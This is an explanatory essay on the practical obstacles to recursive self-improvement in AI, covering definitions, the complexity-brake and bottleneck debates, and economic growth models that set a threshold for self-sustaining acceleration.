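# Practical obstacles to recursive self-improvement in AI: complexity, data, experiment time and physical infrastructure

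## What recursive self-improvement is and what could slow it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help more. The idea dates from the 1960s but stayed theoretical until the mid-2020s, when the leading AI companies began to hand much of their programming and experimentation to the systems they were building. Some researchers expect the loop to set off an "intelligence explosion", a term that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Others agree that the loop exists but expect it to weaken considerably, because research also requires experiments, data, calendar time, chips and electricity, and a more intelligent system does not automatically provide more of those.

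### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Today it is usually a large language model, a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text. Developers can improve one by using more computing power ("compute") or by writing better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts nearly everything except hardware as software, including the network's structure, the training algorithm, methods for obtaining good data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts around the finished model. The two routes overlap. GPT-3 was essentially a larger version of GPT-2, yet it gained the ability to write working computer code.

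Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's structure that might let it learn more from the same text. Researchers test ideas on small models first because a full-sized run is too expensive for an untested idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only about 10%. Meanwhile, other staff collect and filter text, generate synthetic examples and build practice tasks.

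The main training run comes next. It adjusts the network's internal settings until the network predicts text well, and can last three months or more. In post-training, which follows, developers fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Finally, they test what the model can do and look for faults and dangerous behaviour before deciding whether to release it. The steps overlap in practice, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that a failure at any step can delay the whole process.

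AI already does much of this work. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they run experiments, monitor training runs and repair research infrastructure. OpenAI sorts the work of its AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) into six phases taken from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

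Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes much the same distinction. The company's model, Claude, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and engineers who give it a goal no longer need to supply the method. But Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's ability to choose the goal.

### Good's argument and its modern form

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

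Good's premises deliver one better machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them, so his "unquestionably" depends on a further assumption. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies the implicit assumption that the design step can be repeated, with each system better at AI research than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers made a related assumption explicit in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

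Whether repeated self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends partly on the size of each step. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 points better on some scale of ability, that successor manages a further 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker and the process never ends, but no machine ever gets 20 points above the start. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input holds the loop back.

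The modern argument involves a workforce of AI researchers rather than a single brilliant machine. It requires agency, meaning an AI system's ability to plan and carry out long research projects without human direction, and enough compute to run very many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The chips can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). Chan and colleagues divide that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on one set of research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, or about a researcher's working day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people that a frontier company employs.

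This automated workforce then finds better software, which makes each copy cheaper to run or more capable, so the next round of research begins with a larger effective workforce. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating progress from algorithms, data and code alone, on a roughly constant stock of chips. Past technologies had feedback loops too. For example, better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over, since each advance would speed up a growing share of the research process.

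The estimate of 20 million is best read as an upper limit on labour. It assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and that the company would use all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. It is also a poor guide to how much 20 million researchers would discover. Copies of one model may keep producing the same ideas. They need chips to test ideas as well as to produce them, and some of the information they need may come only from long experiments or from outside the data centre.

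In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reduces the unstated assumptions behind recursive self-improvement to three conditions. The loop must be closed, so that models can keep producing models; it must amplify itself, with bigger gains each time; and it must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but predicts that friction will undermine all three conditions and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

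### What people mean by "RSI"

Arguments about recursive self-improvement (RSI) often go wrong because people use the term differently. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the common uses. Some people use RSI to mean any contribution by AI to better AI, which has been happening for years. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, and still others for full automation. Anthropic, in the last group, defines RSI as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet.

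Individual authors also use the term in more than one of these senses. Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece, elsewhere distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity accelerates and compounds. Ord uses the term for everything from slight assistance to full automation, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the technical literature uses the same vocabulary for quite different ambitions, from models that revise their own answers to models that conduct AI research.

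The more useful question for predicting how fast AI will advance is whether acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Roughly, this requires each improvement to speed up further improvements more than proportionally.

Neither of the other definitions settles this. A company could automate every research job and still find each advance harder than the last, so that progress slowed even without human researchers. People could also keep choosing the goals while the loop accelerated, because the condition is only that their number need not grow. Partial automation with strong feedback could therefore matter more than full automation with weak feedback.

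### The obstacles

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against the loop. They think it could overcome them, but call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

The first obstacle is diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, researchers had to put in more and more labour to keep progress at the same rate, because they had already made the easier discoveries. Progress also grows more slowly than the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and cannot always divide a hard problem. This second effect may be worse for AI than for humans because, as the Interconnects essay argues, thousands of agents that run on similar models draw on a similar stock of solutions.

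Limits on compute and data could also slow recursive self-improvement. Automated researchers must still test their ideas, and adding researchers without adding chips leaves fewer chips for each test. This shortage is less of a problem if small experiments can predict what will work at full scale than if every test has to grow along with frontier models. Data is also harder to get in some fields than in others. An agent can check within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster, but testing a claim in biology may mean waiting for a laboratory.

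Tasks that AI cannot yet do well could also slow self-improvement, because a process's slowest step limits how fast the whole can go. In computing, this is called Amdahl's law. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly, the whole process would be only ten times faster until something shortened the remaining tenth. Anthropic saw a mild case of this when Claude began writing most of the code and human review of that code became the bottleneck.

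The last item on the list is processes that take time. If every new generation of models needs a three-month training run, a company gets four generations a year, however many researchers it employs. Developers can get around this by improving an existing model through post-training, or by finding more efficient methods that shorten the run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either can help.

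The first of two further obstacles is hidden complexity. A frontier model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that improves one can damage another without anyone noticing. Agents do well when they have a single metric to optimize, such as the error on a test set. The Interconnects essay argues that the best human researchers instead get many ideas to work together and judge trade-offs that no single metric captures. If so, success on narrow research tasks would overstate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. One of the main points in dispute is whether this is a lasting barrier or a skill that models have yet to learn.

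Physical infrastructure could also slow recursive self-improvement. Hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. But Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in compute, which power, capital or the wider economy may come to constrain. A software loop on a fixed stock of chips would run under conditions that AI research has hardly experienced. Anthropic expects progress to continue but allows that chip fabrication or the expansion of the electricity grid could turn out to be the real limit.

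### What "stall" can mean

Anthropic describes a possible future in which the trend "stalls", and considers it unlikely. The scenario includes a flattening curve, a supply chain that cannot keep up, and a sudden loss of chips or electricity, so the single word "stalls" obscures the differences between these events.

An obstacle may slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose that without the obstacle, some measure of AI progress would double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. If the obstacle doubles each of these times, the third doubling arrives after 42 months instead of 21. That matters a great deal to anyone trying to prepare, but progress still accelerates. Evidence that experiments are slow, or that data centres take years to build, often shows only this kind of delay. To show that the acceleration would end, one must also show that the delay does not shrink as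 AI improves.

In a growth spurt, by contrast, progress accelerates until a part of the process that AI does not improve becomes the limit, and then the acceleration fades. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each initially uses half the compute, and AI keeps reducing the amount that only one of them needs, overall efficiency approaches double its original level. It can rise beyond that only if people or AI also improve the other process. Progress that slows in percentage terms can still add up. The linear progress that Lambert forecasts would bring the same absolute gain every year, though each gain would be a smaller fraction of the existing level.

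Progress could also stop because a system reaches a ceiling or an essential input runs out. Few people dispute that this would happen eventually. Chan and colleagues accept that computational and physical limits must end any acceleration at some point, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, even though some of the equations imply it. People disagree about how high the ceiling is. Progress would stop in either case, but a plateau just above the best human researchers would leave a very different world from one many orders of magnitude higher.

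The debate about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, is largely about which of these outcomes to expect and when. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test, which Cunningham quotes. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it does not. Even a four-year doubling would be several times faster than the world economy's doubling time in 2008, which the economist Robin Hanson put at about 15 years.

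## The argument that AI systems are too complex to improve quickly

Companies have no measure of complexity comparable to a chip count or the length of a training run, so the argument that complexity will slow AI progress rests mostly on reasoning and on what people who build AI systems report about their work. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made an influential early version of the argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2045.

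### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves started from the premise that faster hardware is not enough, because someone must also produce the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their argument as covering three ways to get that software, which are understanding the brain in scientific detail, copying a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long, because brain science was not accelerating, a brain scan would not work as a program unless researchers also knew how each part behaves, and AI research faced much the same difficulty as neuroscience.

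They called this difficulty the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. Their main example, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, is the brain. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular rows, but evolution refined every circuit of the brain individually, so understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more". Kling suspects that cancer research and macroeconomics follow the same pattern, with a lot of progress until complexity slows it.

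A reader of Kling's post objected that a new theory can also remove complexity, as Newton's did. Another replied that Newton mainly revealed problems nobody had known about. Both could be right. Forecasts depend on whether simplifications arrive often enough to offset the growing detail, and Allen and Greaves measured neither. AI Impacts similarly objects that saying progress is slow and the distance long does not show that researchers will miss a particular date.

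Evidence has gone against the premise that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Language models have since borne this out, although Cannon had scanning technology in mind. Training adjusts a network's settings automatically, so developers did not need a theory of how people write computer code to build a system that writes it.

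The version of the argument that still holds up is about AI research itself. Lambert discussed the complexity brake in April 2025 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, and again in his essay on lossy self-improvement. The first piece responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which strong coding agents develop into research agents and set off an intelligence explosion. Lambert locates the complexity in the models, the training methods and the organisations that do the training. He accepts that AI is getting better at every narrow task involved, but doubts that combining those tasks into a leading model will speed up nearly as much.

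### Bottlenecks elsewhere in the system

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued more broadly in "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017) that intelligence depends on a whole situation, including a body, an environment, tools and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. For the same reason, Chollet argued, a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

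Chollet added that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. As science expands, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly. He concluded that self-improving systems progress linearly or along an S-curve in practice. He counted human civilisation among these systems, since it has been improving its own tools for millennia.

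Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He agreed that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but argued that it does not follow that it needs a great deal or that gathering it takes decades. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. Human players learn from a vast record of past games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo Zero had neither, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human.

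Go is a favourable case, however. Its rules are exact and every game has a winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs inside a computer. Making code run faster is a similar problem. But finding out whether people will get more use from a new model requires feedback from outside the computer, so Chollet's point about the environment is strongest there.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails the probability is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule needs no prior information about the coin and adapts to any bias, whereas a fixed prediction of 73% suits only coins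 with that bias. If all sequences of flips were equally likely, neither would beat chance. The real world has patterns, so one method can be much more general than another without solving every conceivable problem.

Yudkowsky also proposed testing any argument of this type by asking whether it would equally show that humans could not be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and a bigger brain has more to coordinate, yet humans went to the Moon. This comparison is a good answer to the claim that superhuman intelligence is impossible. It is less useful against the claim that AI cannot improve quickly, because the human lead over chimpanzees took a very long time to build up.

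On bottlenecks, Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially even though it needs a huge number of inputs. Every necessary input has either kept up or been something the economy could work around. This refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, but it does not show that AI progress would explode, because steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers thinking 1,000 times faster, with computers but no new physics or biology experiments, and guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster. He too expected bottlenecks to absorb most of the gain, but he and Chollet disagreed about how much would remain, and neither had data on it.

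Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long written about advanced technology, answers the argument differently in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, describing the self-improvement loop as a large collection of specialised tools that each make some part of research easier. Deep-learning practitioners once had to derive and program gradients, the quantities used to adjust a network's settings, by hand for each family of models. Software such as Theano automated the mathematics and opened the field to many more people. Drexler now sees similar advances across the whole process at once, as better tools for coding, preparing data, tracking experiments and managing compute help many lines of research. He argues that relaxing one bottleneck brings only a small change, but "breaking all of them would mean a revolution".

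If AI loosened nine bottlenecks out of ten, Chollet's argument would still apply to the tenth. In Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier makes a similar point about the last 5% of a process that AI has not automated, which may be a matter of taste, creativity or bureaucracy. He considers such bottlenecks "structural, not incidental". He also gives the best counterargument, which is that AI might find new ways of working that avoid the old constraints. India's pharmaceutical industry did this in the 1990s, when it got around the bottlenecks of Western drug research by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. But the Indian firms needed years of trial and regulatory work, and Krier expects AI's workarounds to take time as well.

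### Why the last few per cent are hard

A feedback loop can run without accelerating if each round takes more resources than it returns. Steve Newman, a software engineer writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, illustrates this in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* with a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The manufacturer invests $5 million in research that makes its process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and cannot fund an accelerating series of improvements.

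Newman thinks AI research could go the same way, partly because of complexity. As a model and its training process become more elaborate, it gets harder to find a change that does not interfere with earlier optimisations, and developers must do more work to retune the system around each new method. He also says intelligence itself might become harder to increase beyond the human level, as there are more facts to hold in mind and subtler connections to make between them. He calls this only "conceivable" and offers no evidence that such a limit is near.

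Lambert's first friction is a more concrete form of the argument. He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. For example, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project gives agents direct access to chips and lets them try to lower a model's test loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen. But people won't necessarily find a model with a lower loss more useful. Wissner-Gross (2026) reports in *Welcome to December 6, 2026* that Anthropic published its own record of loss with a warning that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

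Post-training is Lambert's main example. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Suppose a team trains a model on extra programming problems and its programming score rises by two points. The training has altered settings that the model also uses for translation, conversation and following instructions, and any of these may now be slightly worse. The team has to find the damage, which may be in a skill it did not think to test. It can then add examples to repair that skill, but these may undo part of the gain in programming.

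The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of changes. If 20 changes each help on their own, there are 190 pairs that might conflict and more than a million combinations that a team could try. Nobody tests them all, so researchers rely on judgement. Lambert's figure for the last few per cent is based on experience of training models, not measurement, but the mechanism behind it is plausible.

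Lambert's argument has some historical support. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people were excited about AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically searching for better network designs and settings. Lambert recalls that it never changed his job. Drexler cites the same techniques as a success, because they often find good settings with a tenth of the computation that a simple exhaustive search needs. Both accounts can be true, because a tool can make one task ten times more efficient without changing the job much if that task is a small part of it.

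One objection is that human researchers faced the same complexity and still made progress. They did not know in advance how the parts of a model would interact, so they ran broad tests, looked for what had gone wrong and added a new test whenever users found a fault. An AI system as good as those researchers could do the same around the clock. On this view, complexity explains why research takes effort but is no reason to expect AI to be worse at it than people.

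People made that progress with a growing supply of chips, which a loop driven by software alone would lack, and this weakens the objection. Still, complexity would prevent an acceleration only if AI handled it much worse than people do, or if it grew faster than AI's ability to deal with it. Lambert's essay mostly defends the first possibility, describing today's agents as "a cross between a genius and a 5 year old", but that description may not fit later agents.

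Lambert has since become more specific about what he thinks AI will automate. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), published in October, he calls it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least for choosing network designs and data for the current class of models. He also expects agents to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips, but he does not expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature". He therefore now defends a narrower barrier, the need for new ideas, such as a successor to the methods that let models reason for longer before answering. Krier similarly distinguishes exploiting an existing paradigm, which current systems do well, from creating a new one.

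### More agents and limited budgets

Lambert's second friction is that each extra agent working in parallel contributes less, which limits how far a company can overcome complexity by adding more of them. He says a researcher who moves from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a lot, and some people can still benefit from 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He expects AI managers to meet the same problem soon after human ones do, so that the final limits are the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed for experiments.

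The argument is weakest where it moves from human managers to AI managers. A person runs out of tasks partly because their time and attention are limited, whereas AI systems could share the planning. Drexler treats the coordination of tools as another task to automate. Newman is sceptical of an explosion but expects AI researchers to be several times as productive per hour as people, partly because they could communicate with each other at much higher bandwidth.

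In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine their abilities inefficiently, so that one better mind can beat many weaker ones. The game also supports Lambert's doubts about adding more agents of the same quality. If both are right, the number of copies of an AI system matters less than whether each new generation has better judgement.

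Lambert has also changed his view slightly on this point. In *Where I stand on RSI* (September 2026), he says that an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown made him appreciate how much companies can accelerate in the short term by setting thousands of agents to work on important, measurable problems. He warns against mistaking this for recursive self-improvement. A company that buys ten times as many agent-hours will get more done, but the gain comes from the extra chips unless the agents also make their successors better at research.

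Lambert's third friction is that budgets limit resources and people decide who gets them. AI companies must raise capital, turn new computing power into revenue and pay for research at the same time. Research leaders, who oversee both the human researchers and the AI systems, choose which projects to back. Agents today make mostly local improvements, using less than $1 million of resources a day. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute to run the whole process on their own.

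In March Lambert said resources and politics were permanent but not "a substantial friction". By September he was calling them a major factor, and doubted that companies preparing to go public could keep devoting a constant fraction of their growing compute to research. This argument has less to do with complexity than the other two, and it depends on decisions that could change. Executives who saw agents making better use of chips than their human staff would have a strong commercial reason to give the agents more chips, though investors who wanted profits sooner would press them not to.

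### Tasks that nobody lists

Forecasters usually predict research automation by dividing a researcher's job into tasks, judging when AI will be able to do each one, and adding up the results. Hidden complexity makes this method unreliable because the list of tasks tends to leave out work that nobody has written down. For example, the list might include "run experiments" but leave out how an experienced researcher glances at a training curve, suspects a fault in the data and stops the run a day before the problem would have shown up in the results.

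Some of this knowledge has never been written down. Newman quotes a journalist and an AI researcher who were constantly surprised by how many questions have no good answer online or in books, although some expert knows the answer and never bothered to record it. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people who use it, such as a master chef, may be unable to explain it fully. A model that learns from written text would have little chance to pick up either kind.

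Other omissions come from interactions between tasks. Anthropic, for example, found that faster coding left more for people to review. By Amdahl's law, even a small omission can limit how much the whole job speeds up. The person compiling the list can't easily estimate how much is missing, because they don't know what they failed to notice.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a recurring cycle in which a new model amazes people but begins to seem dumb after a month or so of use. He said research then gets held up wherever the model has poor judgement or cannot check itself, and that a model may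 write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times more productive.

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which AI masters everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but still falls short in real use. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces skills that carry over to new tasks. Both were answering a request for the best case against rapid progress, so their remarks show what experts consider possible more than what experts expect.

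AI companies are also trying to capture experts' tacit knowledge. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), a blog post, describes a data industry, worth about $10 billion, that hires specialists to turn their work into practice environments for AI. An expert in cross-border company buyouts, for example, would assemble the documents and spreadsheets, set a task and define success. AI developers buy thousands of these environments. Lambert reports that many are poor, but thinks the faults can be fixed. A model can also learn a skill that no one has described by practising it, as AlphaGo Zero did, provided that the environment gives it feedback on when it has done well.

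The argument from unlisted tasks also can't be tested unless the sceptic names the missing skill beforehand. Otherwise, each time AI masters a supposedly difficult task, the sceptic can say that the real difficulty lies in another task that nobody has listed yet. Lambert does name the missing skills in his September essay, where he accepts that designing and testing experiments will soon be ten times faster, but not that generating hypotheses or building intuition will be. Charlie O'Neill, the third researcher in Patel's discussion, names absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next.

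### Which claims can be tested

Chollet is almost certainly right that some bottleneck will always remain, but little follows from this alone. Yudkowsky says that assuming something is harmless because it is limited is like taking comfort in the fact that a supernova is not infinitely hot. The important questions are how much the bottleneck limits progress and whether it loosens as AI improves, and both are empirical.

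Researchers could test Lambert's claim about post-training by giving agents the whole job. The agents and an experienced human team would each receive the same base model, amount of compute and broad goal. Judges would score both models on announced measures and on skills that neither team knew would count. If the agents won on the announced measures but lost on the hidden ones, Lambert would be right about the present generation. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether the gap was closing, which bears more directly on self-improvement than any single result.

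A company could test the claim about parallel agents by varying the number of agents while holding the compute for experiments fixed, then counting the distinct discoveries that still hold at full scale. Counts of experiments or lines of code would be poor measures because duplicated work raises both. To test for unlisted tasks, the company could record each time a person had to step in during a long project, and why. Hidden complexity would keep producing new reasons, whereas a few recurring reasons that disappeared with better models would suggest that AI was working through a limited set of tasks.

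The premise about creating new paradigms is the hardest to test, because such breakthroughs are rare and people often recognise them only years later. Lambert says "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would make him revise his view of recursive self-improvement, which he now sees mainly as a way to sustain progress as costs grow exponentially. He also allows that AI companies may already have seen breakthroughs they have not made public.

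Newman proposed four things to watch: how fast AI improves relative to research spending, how advanced AI's contributions to research are, how much leading models still depend on human-made data, and what they cost to run. AI's contributions to research have changed most visibly since he wrote. He believed then that AI did only routine coding and some data work. Agents now take part in every phase of research at OpenAI, although they do little of the high-level planning. Newman thought this kind of advance was necessary for a takeoff but not sufficient. He considered the comparison with spending most important, because progress that depends on exponentially growing budgets will slow when the budgets level off.

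## Growth models: when the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

The disputes over complexity leave open how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be before progress speeds up by itself. Economists can help answer this because they have long modelled how past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. Their models identify which quantities to measure, but cannot supply the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues have used one of these models to make a first rough estimate.

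### From research labour to a feedback loop

The usual starting point is an equation from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. For AI, it describes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, or A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Matching GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text took about 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, so by that measure A rose 700-fold. In Ord's notation, the equation is:

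yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because doubling the number of researchers usually yields less than twice the progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only as far as the work can be split into different useful tasks. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

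Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant. By the time A has quadrupled, the yearly improvement has doubled in absolute terms, since 4^0.5 is 2, but halved relative to A. A field that used to improve by 40% a year now improves by 20%. If λ is 1, the field needs twice as many researchers to get back to 40%.

Economists describe such relationships with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in one input. In the example, a 1% rise in A increases the yearly improvement by 0.5%, so the elasticity is 0.5. It would have to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate with a constant number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also find it too low for accelerating growth without some additional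 feedback.

Recursive self-improvement would provide that feedback. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms (A) make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. Capability (C) also depends on training compute, which the model holds fixed. The strength of the "core" loop between A and C is the product of its two elasticities. If a 1% rise in A raises C by 2%, and each 1% rise in C increases the yearly improvement in A by 0.2%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Adding the direct effect of 0.5 gives a total elasticity of 0.9.

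The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that this total exceeds 1:

direct effect of A + (effect of A on C × effect of C on the yearly improvement) > 1

When the total is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, and progress fades unless someone adds researchers or chips. At exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, so A grows exponentially. Above 1, each advance raises the growth rate, even if no one adds researchers or chips.

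Near the threshold, these outcomes take a long time to diverge. Over ten doublings of A, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate halves if the total elasticity is 0.9 and doubles if it is 1.1. A company could cross the threshold without noticing much at first. The condition also does not determine how fast progress is to begin with, and a company below the threshold could still speed up for years by buying more chips.

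### What the available numbers imply

Nobody has measured how much a more capable AI system adds to the yearly improvement in algorithms. To make use of the data that do exist, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort. This assumes that all three run into the same diminishing returns, so that the history of human research can indicate what will happen when AI does more of the work. They can then rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

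returns to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

If algorithmic efficiency has been growing steadily, the returns to research effort (r) equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Steady growth means that the increase in effort has just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is 1.

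For the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one scale. They define C as the exponential of the index, so each extra point multiplies C by a constant. Across past models, doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, which makes the elasticity about 6.5. They assume that more efficient algorithms raise capability the same way extra training compute does.

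If x is the second factor, the condition is 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be greater than about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Evidence at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would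 have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

This estimate is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain in an engineer's productivity also raises total research effort by less, because experiments need chips too. The estimate also combines a survey about one model with the ECI score of another.

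But 9% is an average, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each of the first eight points had added only 3%, each of the last eight would have had to add about 15% to reach the same fourfold total. The current value could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is well below it. For this reason, and because the inputs are so uncertain, Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

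The 9% threshold estimated by Cunningham and colleagues could also be wrong. They list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure without changing the assumed growth in research effort would lower the threshold to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes.

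A second way to estimate x uses spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much it expects to gain from having more of them. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a measure of how well greater capability substitutes for more copies, which older studies put at between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the measure is 0.3, and essentially all of it if the measure is 0.15. AI companies publish almost nothing about this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

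### How a bottleneck ends a growth spurt

The condition applies to a single point in time. An elasticity that exceeds the threshold today may fall as research advances, and the model represents bottlenecks as falls of this kind.

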